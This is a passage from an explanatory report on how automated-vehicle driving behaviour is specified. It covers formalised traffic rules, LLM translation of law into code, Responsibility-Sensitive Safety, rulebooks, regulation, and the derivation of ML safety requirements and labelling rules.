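Maierhofer and colleagues then checked the motorway rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them filmed from drones above German motorways. About 63% kept the safe distance for the few seconds they were recorded, 78% kept to the speed limits, and 95% never braked without cause. Only 37% obeyed all eight of the rules tested. At the junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign and so counted as obeying it.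 Many drivers who did pass one rolled slowly across the line.

The law mostly supplies the number for speed limits, so the drivers who broke them were probably just speeding. The following-distance result depends on the chosen values, and even more drivers would have failed with a human reaction time in place of 0.3 seconds. Whoever specifies a planner must decide whether it should obey the formalised rule or drive as people do, since these recordings suggest that it often can't do both. Maierhofer and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they expect short reaction times to let automated vehicles obey strictly without holding up traffic.

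### "Reasonable" and "with due care"

Some legal terms are harder to replace with a number. Lawyers call words such as "reasonable" and "due care" open-textured, meaning that their application to new cases is not settled in advance. Passing a row of parked cars at 40 km/h may be careful at five in the morning and careless when children are walking home. A drafter could add rules about children, ice and balls rolling into the road, but "due care" is meant to cover the cases nobody listed. Courts decide afterwards whether a driver met the standard, and their decisions slowly accumulate as examples.

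Like "pedestrian", "reasonable driving" is hard to define, but people also disagree more about individual cases. People who cannot define "pedestrian" still agree about whether nearly any photograph shows one. Two experienced drivers can watch the same overtaking manoeuvre and disagree about whether it was reasonable, so collecting judgements case by case won't always produce a right answer to check against.

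### Translating the law with language models

Formalising rules by hand is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that the literature contained no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules. Researchers have since tried using large language models for this work. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues note that earlier methods, including one Zin published in 2025, relied on people to resolve ambiguities first, a step they wanted to remove. They gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and asked it to translate each into Prolog, a logic programming language.

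The best method had the model first identify who does what under which conditions, then describe the traffic scene, including facts left implicit in the rule, and then write the code. It got 15 of the 20 rules right. A prompt with worked examples got 12 right, and one that used a simplified form of English got 11. With so few rules, a gap of three or four between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

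With one prompt, the model mistakenly turned "straight ahead or left" into "straight ahead and left". All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, missing the causal link between the narrow lane and the ban. The model also tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

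GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer such errors. Zin and colleagues also report a problem that a better model would not fix. Given a phrase like "safe distance", GPT-4.1 tended to write a condition called safe_distance and leave it undefined. This translation is faithful, because the law does not specify a number for the distance either.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on a larger scale, with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 896 distinct combinations of road features. They first had to find which provisions apply where. Before it was trained for this task, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, found nearly all the scene features relevant to a provision but also returned many irrelevant ones. For example, it would tag any provision that mentioned traffic lights with "intersection". Only 19% of its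 matches were correct. Training it on a structured catalogue of traffic scenes raised this to 76%.

They then had the model write out what a driver must and must not do in each scene. They scored each answer by the words it shared with a human-written one, using F1, which penalises both omissions and wrong additions and equals 1 for a perfect match. The unaided model scored 0.23 on duties and 0.15 on prohibitions, and the full method scored 0.73 and 0.77. Because the scores measure shared words, 0.73 does not mean that 73% of the duties were right, and an answer that dropped the word "not" would score almost as well. The output is also prose, so someone would still have to turn a duty to slow down into a speed.

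Jian and colleagues also used their rules to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions in a Chinese competition. The 15 test scenarios combined real roads with simulated traffic. In these tests, 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, for example by crossing a double solid line, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. These rates are weak evidence about commercial fleets, because the tests used research systems in scenarios designed to provoke violations. But most of the systems broke the law on solid lines, which is about as precise as traffic law gets. A later section describes a recall over another fairly clear rule, the duty to stop for school buses.

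### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a formal model of "reasonable care" called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving technology company Mobileye. No way of driving rules out every crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from swerving into it. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS states such assumptions as numbers and derives from them each driver's duties to the others.

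It starts from five rules of common sense. A driver should not run into the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on right of way, should take care where the view is limited, and should avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another. For the first of these, the minimum distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead),

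or zero if this comes out negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate before it responds. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_lead.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_own = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 metres and speeds up to 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

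| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Response takes 1 second, instead of 0.5 | 103 m |
| Front car could stop dead | 135 m |

The formula is exact, but the safety of the gap it gives depends almost entirely on the assumed parameters. If a is zero, it becomes the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used for German motorways, and their values give 11 metres. The same formula can therefore give a gap of 11 metres or 79. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. They want regulators to set the parameters, and they allow different values for people and machines, or for ice and dry road.

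When the distance becomes too short, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate by no more than a during the response time, then requires it to brake at b_own or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the prescribed braking restores a safe distance or stops the car before it can hit anything. The proof holds as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_lead and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, and confirmed that RSS is safe for driving along a lane.

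Supporters of RSS have a good case. If every road user followed its rules and its assumptions held, there would be no crashes. The rules apply however the planner was built, so engineers can check a learned planner's choices against them, even while the car is driving, as a later section describes. The car can work out its limits for each other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest, which keeps the computation manageable. Proving safety by mileage instead looks hopeless to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who estimate that it would take some 30 billion miles and have to start again after every change to the planning software. The parameters in RSS are also explicit, so anyone who dislikes them can argue for others.

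Maierhofer and colleagues, writing about junctions, object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not come from national law. The objection seems only partly fair, since RSS formalises the duty of care, which is itself law. But no statute or court set the numbers in RSS, and a manufacturer could follow them and still lose a lawsuit.

Perception errors matter more in practice. The distance formula assumes that the gap and the speeds are known. In the first case above, if the front car is travelling at 27 m/s but the sensors measure 30, the car calculates a required distance about 11 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, through independent sensor systems and a statistical model of their errors. In Tempe, though, the software tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted that she would enter the car's path, and a distance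 rule using those predictions would probably have reacted no sooner.

RSS doesn't require progress either. A car that never moves complies with the rule on following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to allow brisk driving, and they reject interpretations so cautious that a car could never change lanes in traffic, but RSS doesn't require a planner to drive briskly. A 79-metre gap is also hard to keep on a crowded motorway, because other drivers will pull into it and the car must fall back each time.

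The rules also don't require courtesy. Drivers who keep a legal distance can comply whether or not they open a gap for someone struggling to merge. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. If so, the right RSS parameters may differ from city to city.

### When the rules conflict

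Suppose a van has stopped on a two-way street and is blocking its lane. The car behind it can wait, possibly for hours, or cross a solid line into the oncoming lane. Almost any human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round, at least after a while. A specification that contains both "never cross a solid line" and "complete the journey" does not determine what the car should do until someone decides which rule takes priority.

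*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to state how an automated vehicle should drive, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed still does so as briefly as possible. The rulebook then ranks the rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates some higher-ranked rule less badly.

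The ranking can be partial. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary to pass at a better distance. Their rulebook ranks "do not stay blocked" above both "stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles", but doesn't rank those two against each other. Either way of passing therefore ranks above stopping, and the developer has to choose between them. The car squeezes past if the developer ranks staying in the lane above clearance, and crosses the boundary if the developer ranks clearance higher.

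The van leaves no room to squeeze past. With avoiding a collision always at the top, three possible rulebooks lead to these results:

| Ranking below "avoid collisions" | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Solid line, then blockage | Waits until the van moves, even if that takes all day |
| Blockage, then solid line | Crosses once the oncoming lane is clear, even if the van is about to leave |
| Solid line except after a 60-second wait, then blockage | Waits a minute, then crosses once the oncoming lane is clear |

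The third comes closest to what people do, but it needed an exception inside a rule as well as a ranking. No statute specifies the 60 seconds. A strict ranking cannot express "a short wait is better than crossing, but a long one is worse", because no amount of waiting outweighs breaking a higher-ranked rule. Rulebooks let developers make such trade-offs by merging two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Developers must then choose the weights too, much as they do for the reward functions that a later section covers.

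Two of the German rulings that Zin and colleagues used complicate the case further. One lets a driver cross a solid line only in exceptional cases, and the other forbids crossing it to pass a vehicle that has stopped for oncoming traffic before turning left. A broken-down van might count as an exceptional case, but from behind it can look much like a van waiting to turn. Even with a perfect ranking, the automated vehicle would still have to perceive the difference.

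Rankings also make moral choices explicit, and some of these are uncomfortable. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car that cannot stop must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. They say this fully captures the idea behind RSS. But unless a rule about harm ranks higher still, the same ordering would make the car accept a deadly crash caused by someone else to avoid a dented bumper that was its own fault. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulation, based on public debate, to settle such priorities.

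### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far chosen a standard much closer to "due care" than to a rulebook. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the legal benchmark already used for human drivers. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, behaving predictably and minimising risk to all road users. The draft does not rank them, so it leaves open what a vehicle should do when they conflict.

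The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising government correspondence with a parliamentary committee, reports that the full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027.

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027, so it is not yet binding in late 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA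 called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Whether careful and competent driving can be tested depends on what counts as a test. A computer cannot decide whether driving is careful and competent, and the Department's call for evidence produced no clear definition. The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Britain has too little automated driving for statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and the figures would be available only after the vehicles were in use.

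The remaining option is to judge behaviour, as countries do when they test human drivers. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, considering how to assess automated lane-keeping, defines the standard as the proficiency of a driver who qualifies to train as an examiner. An examiner can pass or fail a drive, and regulators could measure how reliable these verdicts are by having several examiners score the same recordings.

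The weak point is inferring from the drives an examiner sees how the vehicle will handle all the others. Examiners have long experience of how people learn and fail, so they can infer that a human learner who handles twenty junctions well will very likely handle the next one. They have much less experience of learned planners, which may also have trained on situations very like the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this objection to scenario testing in general, calling the arguments that a pass will carry over to other situations "weak at best". The Department considers that if vehicles show careful and competent behaviour, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That's plausible, but only crash data from a large fleet could confirm it.

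It is also hard to choose which human drivers to compare the vehicle with. The tenth draft principle says that data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules. If British motorway drivers resemble the German ones Maierhofer and colleagues studied, and regulators read the rules as strictly as that study did, the principle would exclude nearly two-thirds of them. The UN regulation leaves much of the specification to the manufacturer, who must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" is another open-textured word, and the manufacturer's engineers will have to define it numerically before they can build the system.

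## Turning a vehicle safety goal into numbers for a model

Suppose a manufacturer decides to accept at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of driving. The team training the car's lane detector can't use that number directly, because they work with single camera images and measure things like the share of lane markings the detector finds. Someone has to convert the hourly failure rate for the whole car into a score for this one model.

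In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) turn a vehicle safety goal into numbers for a model used in automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A camera feeds a trained lane detector, a tracker uses the detected markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway, and never overtakes. This is about as simple as automated driving gets, but the US road safety agency NHTSA identified five vehicle-level safety goals and 73 safety requirements for a generic system of this kind. The case study follows one of those goals.

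### From hours of driving to camera frames

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The vehicle requirement is that the car's outline stays within the safe drivable area under all conditions in its operational design domain, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That figure depends heavily on whether a person is watching the road. The paper compares it with a supervised lane-keeping system, which might acceptably fail once in 1,000 hours, or 100,000 times as often, because the driver will probably correct it.

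A driver-supervised system still needs a safety target, even if the usual hazard analysis gives it no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hands-off driving feature that switches itself on outside its permitted conditions. The hazard falls below the lowest ASIL under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but ISO 21448 still requires the remaining risk to be assessed against an acceptance criterion.

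Shahbeigi and colleagues next assign the perception system a share of the vehicle's allowed failure rate, using published failure rates for components of automated vehicles. The system's error in estimating the car's lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with an allowed failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. When no lane markings are visible, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds. The case study later converts this to 94 frames, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

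A conventional requirement for the lane detector would be that, when lane markings are visible, it outputs their positions to the tracker. This leaves out how often the detector may be wrong, by how much and for how long. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore write requirements for learned components with a template that has a slot for each of these:

| Slot | Meaning | For lane centring |
|---|---|---|
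| Context | The part of the operational design domain in which the requirement holds | A highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true for it to apply | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Lateral error |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | At most 0.66 m |
| Input number | How many frames to judge together | 143 consecutive frames |
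| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | Below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How sure the developers must be | Left for later work |

Other requirements for the component cover false detections, missed markings and long gaps. One sets a threshold of 30 centimetres so that debris and flecks of worn paint do not count as lane markings. Another allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. That count includes frames in which the detector correctly reports no marking, because the tracker still has no detection to use, so the requirement restricts the roads as well as the model.

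The last step produces figures that a machine learning team can test:

- **Accuracy** of at least 0.889. This is the share of all outputs that are right.
- **Recall** above 0.910. This is the share of real markings that the detector finds.
- **Precision** above 0.995. This is the share of reported markings that are real.
- **Mean squared error** below 0.66 metres for the positions of correctly detected markings.

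### Testing the derivation

The required accuracy depends on how errors are spread over time. Suppose errors in different frames were independent. If the detector is wrong in a fraction p of frames, the chance that it is wrong in 143 frames in a row is p¹⁴³. Setting this equal to the budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.862, so a detector that gets 86% of its frames wrong would meet the requirement.

At the other extreme, a single cause might make the model wrong on every frame in the run. The chance of 143 wrong frames is then the same as the chance of one, so the error rate per frame must be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. No plausible test set of images could confirm a rate that low.

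Real errors fall between these two cases, and on a highway they are probably closer to the second. The car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so successive images are nearly identical. If the detector mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

Shahbeigi and colleagues model this with an error probability that grows by 5% with each frame. From the budget they calculate a starting probability of 0.027, and so an accuracy of 0.973. The 0.027 can be reproduced by multiplying 143 frame probabilities together, each 1.05 times the last. But those values pass 1 at the 76th frame and reach about 27 by the end. Capping them at 1 gives a starting probability of about 0.24, so the mistake makes the requirement stricter than the model warrants.

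The assumed growth of 5% per frame affects the required accuracy more. By the same calculation, growth of 2% requires an accuracy of about 0.79, and growth of 10% requires 0.999. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume the rate, but a team with a working detector could measure how the detector's errors cluster on recorded drives.

They then adopt 0.889 instead of 0.973, which allows four times as many errors. They justify this by citing mitigations elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. These could be good reasons, since a tracker can bridge short gaps, but no calculation connects them to 0.889. Without one, nobody can tell whether the figure would still be right if the tracker changed.

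The recall and precision figures don't fit well with the accuracy figure either. Any detector with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy requirement of 0.889 adds no constraint. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the recall and precision figures partly from a stricter error limit of 0.027, but a detector that only just meets both can still be wrong about 9% of the time when nearly every frame shows a marking. The derivation also limits the share of frames without a detection to 0.798, the value obtained by assuming that errors are independent across 94 frames. It therefore treats the same detector's errors as independent in one step and correlated in another.

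The calculation also mixes units. The budgets for the vehicle and the perception system are per hour, but the calculation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 consecutive runs of that length. If each had a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failing, the hourly rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 150 times the budget for the entire vehicle.

The limit on mean squared position error has the wrong unit, since squaring errors in metres gives square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 81 centimetres, more than the 66 centimetres that the perception requirement permits. Limiting the average also doesn't limit the error in any single frame or run. If the detector placed the lane three metres off for two seconds (200 frames) and was perfect for the rest of an hour, the car could leave its lane, yet the mean squared error for the hour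 would be 0.005 square metres.

Shahbeigi and colleagues call their guidance preliminary and leave the full derivations, and the treatment of confidence, to later papers. They also recognise that a blind spot or a gap in the data can make the detector fail every time on certain inputs. A probability target can't address such failures, so developers must eliminate them, and must go back through the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. This rule probably protects the public more than the 0.889 figure does, but it covers only the failures that validation finds.

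The figures apply at first to one set of conditions, such as a highway in sunshine. The team then adds rain and other conditions one at a time, with requirements for each, until they cover everything relevant in the operational design domain. Separate requirements prevent good results in sunshine from hiding bad ones in rain, but only for conditions that someone has thought of.

The case study's main virtue is that it shows its steps, so a reader can find the weak ones. Someone reviewing a similar chain could ask the following:

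| Link | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Vehicle goal: 10⁻⁸ per hour | Who accepted this rate, and does it assume a driver who is watching? |
| Perception: 0.66 m for 143 frames | How large may the error grow during those frames, and does one good frame restart the count? |
| Component: 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Is that per hour, per run or per frame? |
| Accuracy: 0.889 | What data show how errors cluster? Has another part of the safety argument already taken credit for the mitigations? |
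| Recall and precision | Does a detector that only just meets both stay within the error rate they came from? |
| Mean squared error | What limits the error in the worst two seconds? |
| Conditions | Does the model meet each figure in rain and at night, or only on average? |

### Frames and encounters

Aviation engineers have the same difficulty. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if its detector finds it in at least six. The safety goal allows the system to miss a sign in no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Treating the images as independent, Pai calculates that the detector may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and sets the limit at 10%, which is a recall of 0.9.

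If misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 0.9 would fail in about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of operations, well within the goal. But a detector that always finds nine signs out of ten and never finds the tenth also has a recall of 0.9, and it fails in one operation out of ten. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it, so testers must use realistic sequences of images. This means counting missed signs as well as missed images. A lane-centring team could likewise count the stretches of road on which its detector fails for too long.

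### An argument that links crashes to missed detections

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a template for the part of a safety case that connects the vehicle to a perception component. The template starts from the probability that the component causes a crash and divides it among dangerous situations. For each situation, it multiplies three terms: how often the situation arises, how likely the component is to make a dangerous series of errors in it, and how likely those errors are to end in a crash. It then splits the second term by conditions that affect perception, such as crowding or bad light, until it reaches error rates that a team can measure on single frames.

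Salay and colleagues work through the case of a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. The tracker keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames in the approach.

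The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11%. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses is then at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these bounds by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

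Nearly 90% of that figure comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. The team's next step is therefore to collect more crowded scenes. Only misses of the car directly ahead count in this argument, whereas ordinary recall gives a parked car across the street the same weight.

Multiplying by how often the situation arises gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash in each tenth of a second, or about one crash in 126 hours of driving. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats every dangerous series of misses as a crash, and the detector was a research model that nobody proposed to put on the road. Even so, a detector with a respectable score on single frames can fall far short of a target like 10⁻⁸ per hour.

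The calculation again assumes independence, and Salay and colleagues say this fails for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to miss in every frame if it misses them once. If one stopped car in a hundred is of that kind, the chance of a dangerous series is at least 1%, a hundred times the calculated figure. Their template can represent this problem because each condition has its own formula linking single frames to series of frames. A team can therefore treat errors caused by rain as independent and errors caused by a car's reflective surface as persistent. However, the team still needs to know which cars are unusual to the detector to choose the right formula.

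### What the guidance requires

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the requirements stage, a team must translate the component's safety requirements into requirements for the model, which must cover at least performance and robustness (how well the model works when conditions vary). The team must also justify the translation and validate it, either through expert review or by simulating a vehicle whose model meets the requirements.

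Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop sign detector. It must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They combine these into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises recall and precision across the detector's confidence settings, and counts a detection only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. They say the team must then show that meeting this score ensures all three original requirements are met.

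It would be hard to show here that a detector with a passing score meets the original requirement. A detector that finds 92% of signs, places them well and raises no false alarms can score 0.92, which passes, although the original requirement was 95%. The robustness requirement applies the same score across levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign, but it doesn't close this gap.

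AMLAS specifies what a team must demonstrate but mostly leaves open how. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the field and found that neither AMLAS nor its companion method for whole systems gives detailed guidance on structuring safety requirements for machine learning components, assessing them or showing that they trace back to the vehicle. Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS, and the lane-centring case study is partly an attempt to fill this gap.

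ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has a chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI, with sections on restricting output errors and on choosing metrics and thresholds. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes fast. Each project must therefore make its own argument that its risk is acceptable. The document also does not cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks that most lane detectors use.

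ISO/PAS 8800 also takes the vehicle-level analysis as given, which Werling and colleagues consider a serious gap. It relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for turning the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this for cars that drive without supervision. That may be why so much of this step, the hardest one, is left to research papers. A manufacturer could follow all these documents carefully and still have to devise its own equivalent of the 0.889.

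### Numbers for a part that may not exist

All these figures measure intermediate results, such as a lane marking or a detected car. An end-to-end model may never produce a list of lane markings, in which case its developers can't measure recall for them. Companies disagree about how much this matters. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known advocates of end-to-end driving, while Mobileye has long favoured separately engineered parts. Waymo and NVIDIA have described designs in between, in which large trained models still produce outputs that other software can check.

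BMW argues for separate parts because they reduce the evidence needed to show that a car is safe. Werling and colleagues warn of an "approval trap", in which a company builds the car as a black box and then tries to prove its safety by driving it, which would take "a substantial fleet and many years of testing". In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the radar misses one and the lidar misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car does not brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take some 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times the number of encounters used to test the sensors.

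This saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, and assuming independence also caused trouble in the lane-centring case. The assumption is more plausible here than for successive frames from one camera, because the sensors work on different physical principles. Still, a pedestrian behind a parked van may be hidden from all three. If that happened in only one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be about ten times the calculated one, yet a thousand encounters would probably not include a single case.

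The best argument for end-to-end models is that intermediate results are only proxies for good driving. The share of lane markings a car detects, for example, is a proxy for how well it stays in its lane. When fresh snow covers the road, a driver follows the tracks of earlier cars, but a planner that receives only lane markings has no information about where to drive. Training the whole model on driving lets it use the tracks, and doesn't penalise it for missing a marking that makes no difference to the path. By this argument, every interface that engineers define between perception and planning adds to the semantic gap, because it passes on only what they thought to include.

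Failures are easier to diagnose in a driving system built from separate parts. When a modular car drifts out of its lane, engineers can look up whether the detector reported the lane markings and whether the tracker used them. With an end-to-end model, they have only the input images and the output path, so they must run experiments to find out what went wrong in between.

Many designs try to keep both advantages by having the trained model also output lane markings or detected objects. Engineers can then measure recall on these outputs as before, but recall may be a poor guide to how the model drives. The model computes its path from internal features and need not use the lane markings it outputs, so it could output every marking correctly and still steer across one.

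The additional outputs are more useful for checking the path. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a vehicle with two layers of software, a learned one that drives and a simpler safety layer with formal guarantees. Designers have traditionally kept learned outputs out of the safety layer because nobody can verify them. This design lets the safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection because it is usually reliable and allows better decisions. It preserves the guarantees by tracking which functions depend on which others, since a function that depends on a faulty one may inherit the fault.

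A check on an end-to-end model can miss an error if it relies on the same internal features as the output it checks. For example, if the model uses the same features to plan its path and report lane markings, it can treat a line of tar as a marking in both outputs. Comparing them would then reveal no error. A separate detector, preferably with a different sensor and different training data, would be more likely to expose the mistake.

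An end-to-end team can also apply the lane-centring limits without a lane detector in the car. It can survey the lanes on a test route, record the path the model chooses, and measure how far that path strays and for how long. This tests the vehicle requirement directly, without converting it through recall and precision. But the team must then meet the full target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and support it with evidence about the whole car.

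## Writing the requirement into training data and labels

A team that has set a recall target for its detector must still supply labelled examples of what the detector should find. In training, the right answer is defined only by these labels, which people produce by following written instructions. The instructions therefore largely serve as a specification, because they determine the right output even for images nobody has collected yet. The team's choice of recordings determines which situations are given a right answer in training.

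*Annotation Instructions*, part of the online manual of the Swedish labelling company Kognic, defines an instruction as "a specification of what you want to be annotated", along with guidance on how to do it. Its example is a rule that the three-dimensional box around a car should leave out the side mirrors. Any project manager, developer or administrator on the project can write such a rule. A planner must account for the mirrors when steering closely past a parked car, but the developer who excludes them may never have read the hazard analysis. *AutoExpert* (2025) treats labelling guidelines as the training set. Software must draw boxes in lidar data after learning only from the guidelines' text and a few images for each class.

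### The rules behind one public dataset

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, made at nuTonomy, the company behind rulebooks. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe how annotators at the labelling company Scale AI worked through two frames per second, using camera, lidar and radar data together. They drew a 3D box around each object, assigned it to one of 23 classes and recorded attributes such as how visible it was.

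The team then discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, since the object was probably hidden or far away. In effect, this sets a minimum size measured in sensor points rather than metres or pixels. A distant pedestrian may have a label in one frame and none in the next, depending on whether a laser beam hit them. Someone who steps behind a parked van also loses their label, even though the annotators saw them go there.

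Datasets have different rules for labelling partly hidden people. In nuScenes, an object keeps the same size throughout its track, so the box around a woman half hidden by a car's bonnet covers her whole body. Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible parts of an object. A detector trained on nuScenes labels therefore has to estimate the hidden part of her body, while one trained on Waymo's camera labels may report just an arm. Either convention can work, but a planner designed for one would misjudge the person's size under the other.

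Scale AI offers its customers several rules for labelling people and what they carry. One assigns the class "Pedestrian with Object" to anyone holding a baby or a large sign, pushing a bicycle, or riding a scooter or skateboard. Under this rule, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, would have had a single, stable label. Customers can also choose whether a pedestrian's bounding box includes the limbs or only spans the shoulders, so the gap a planner leaves depends partly on which box the customer chose.

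### From a labelling choice to a detector's behaviour

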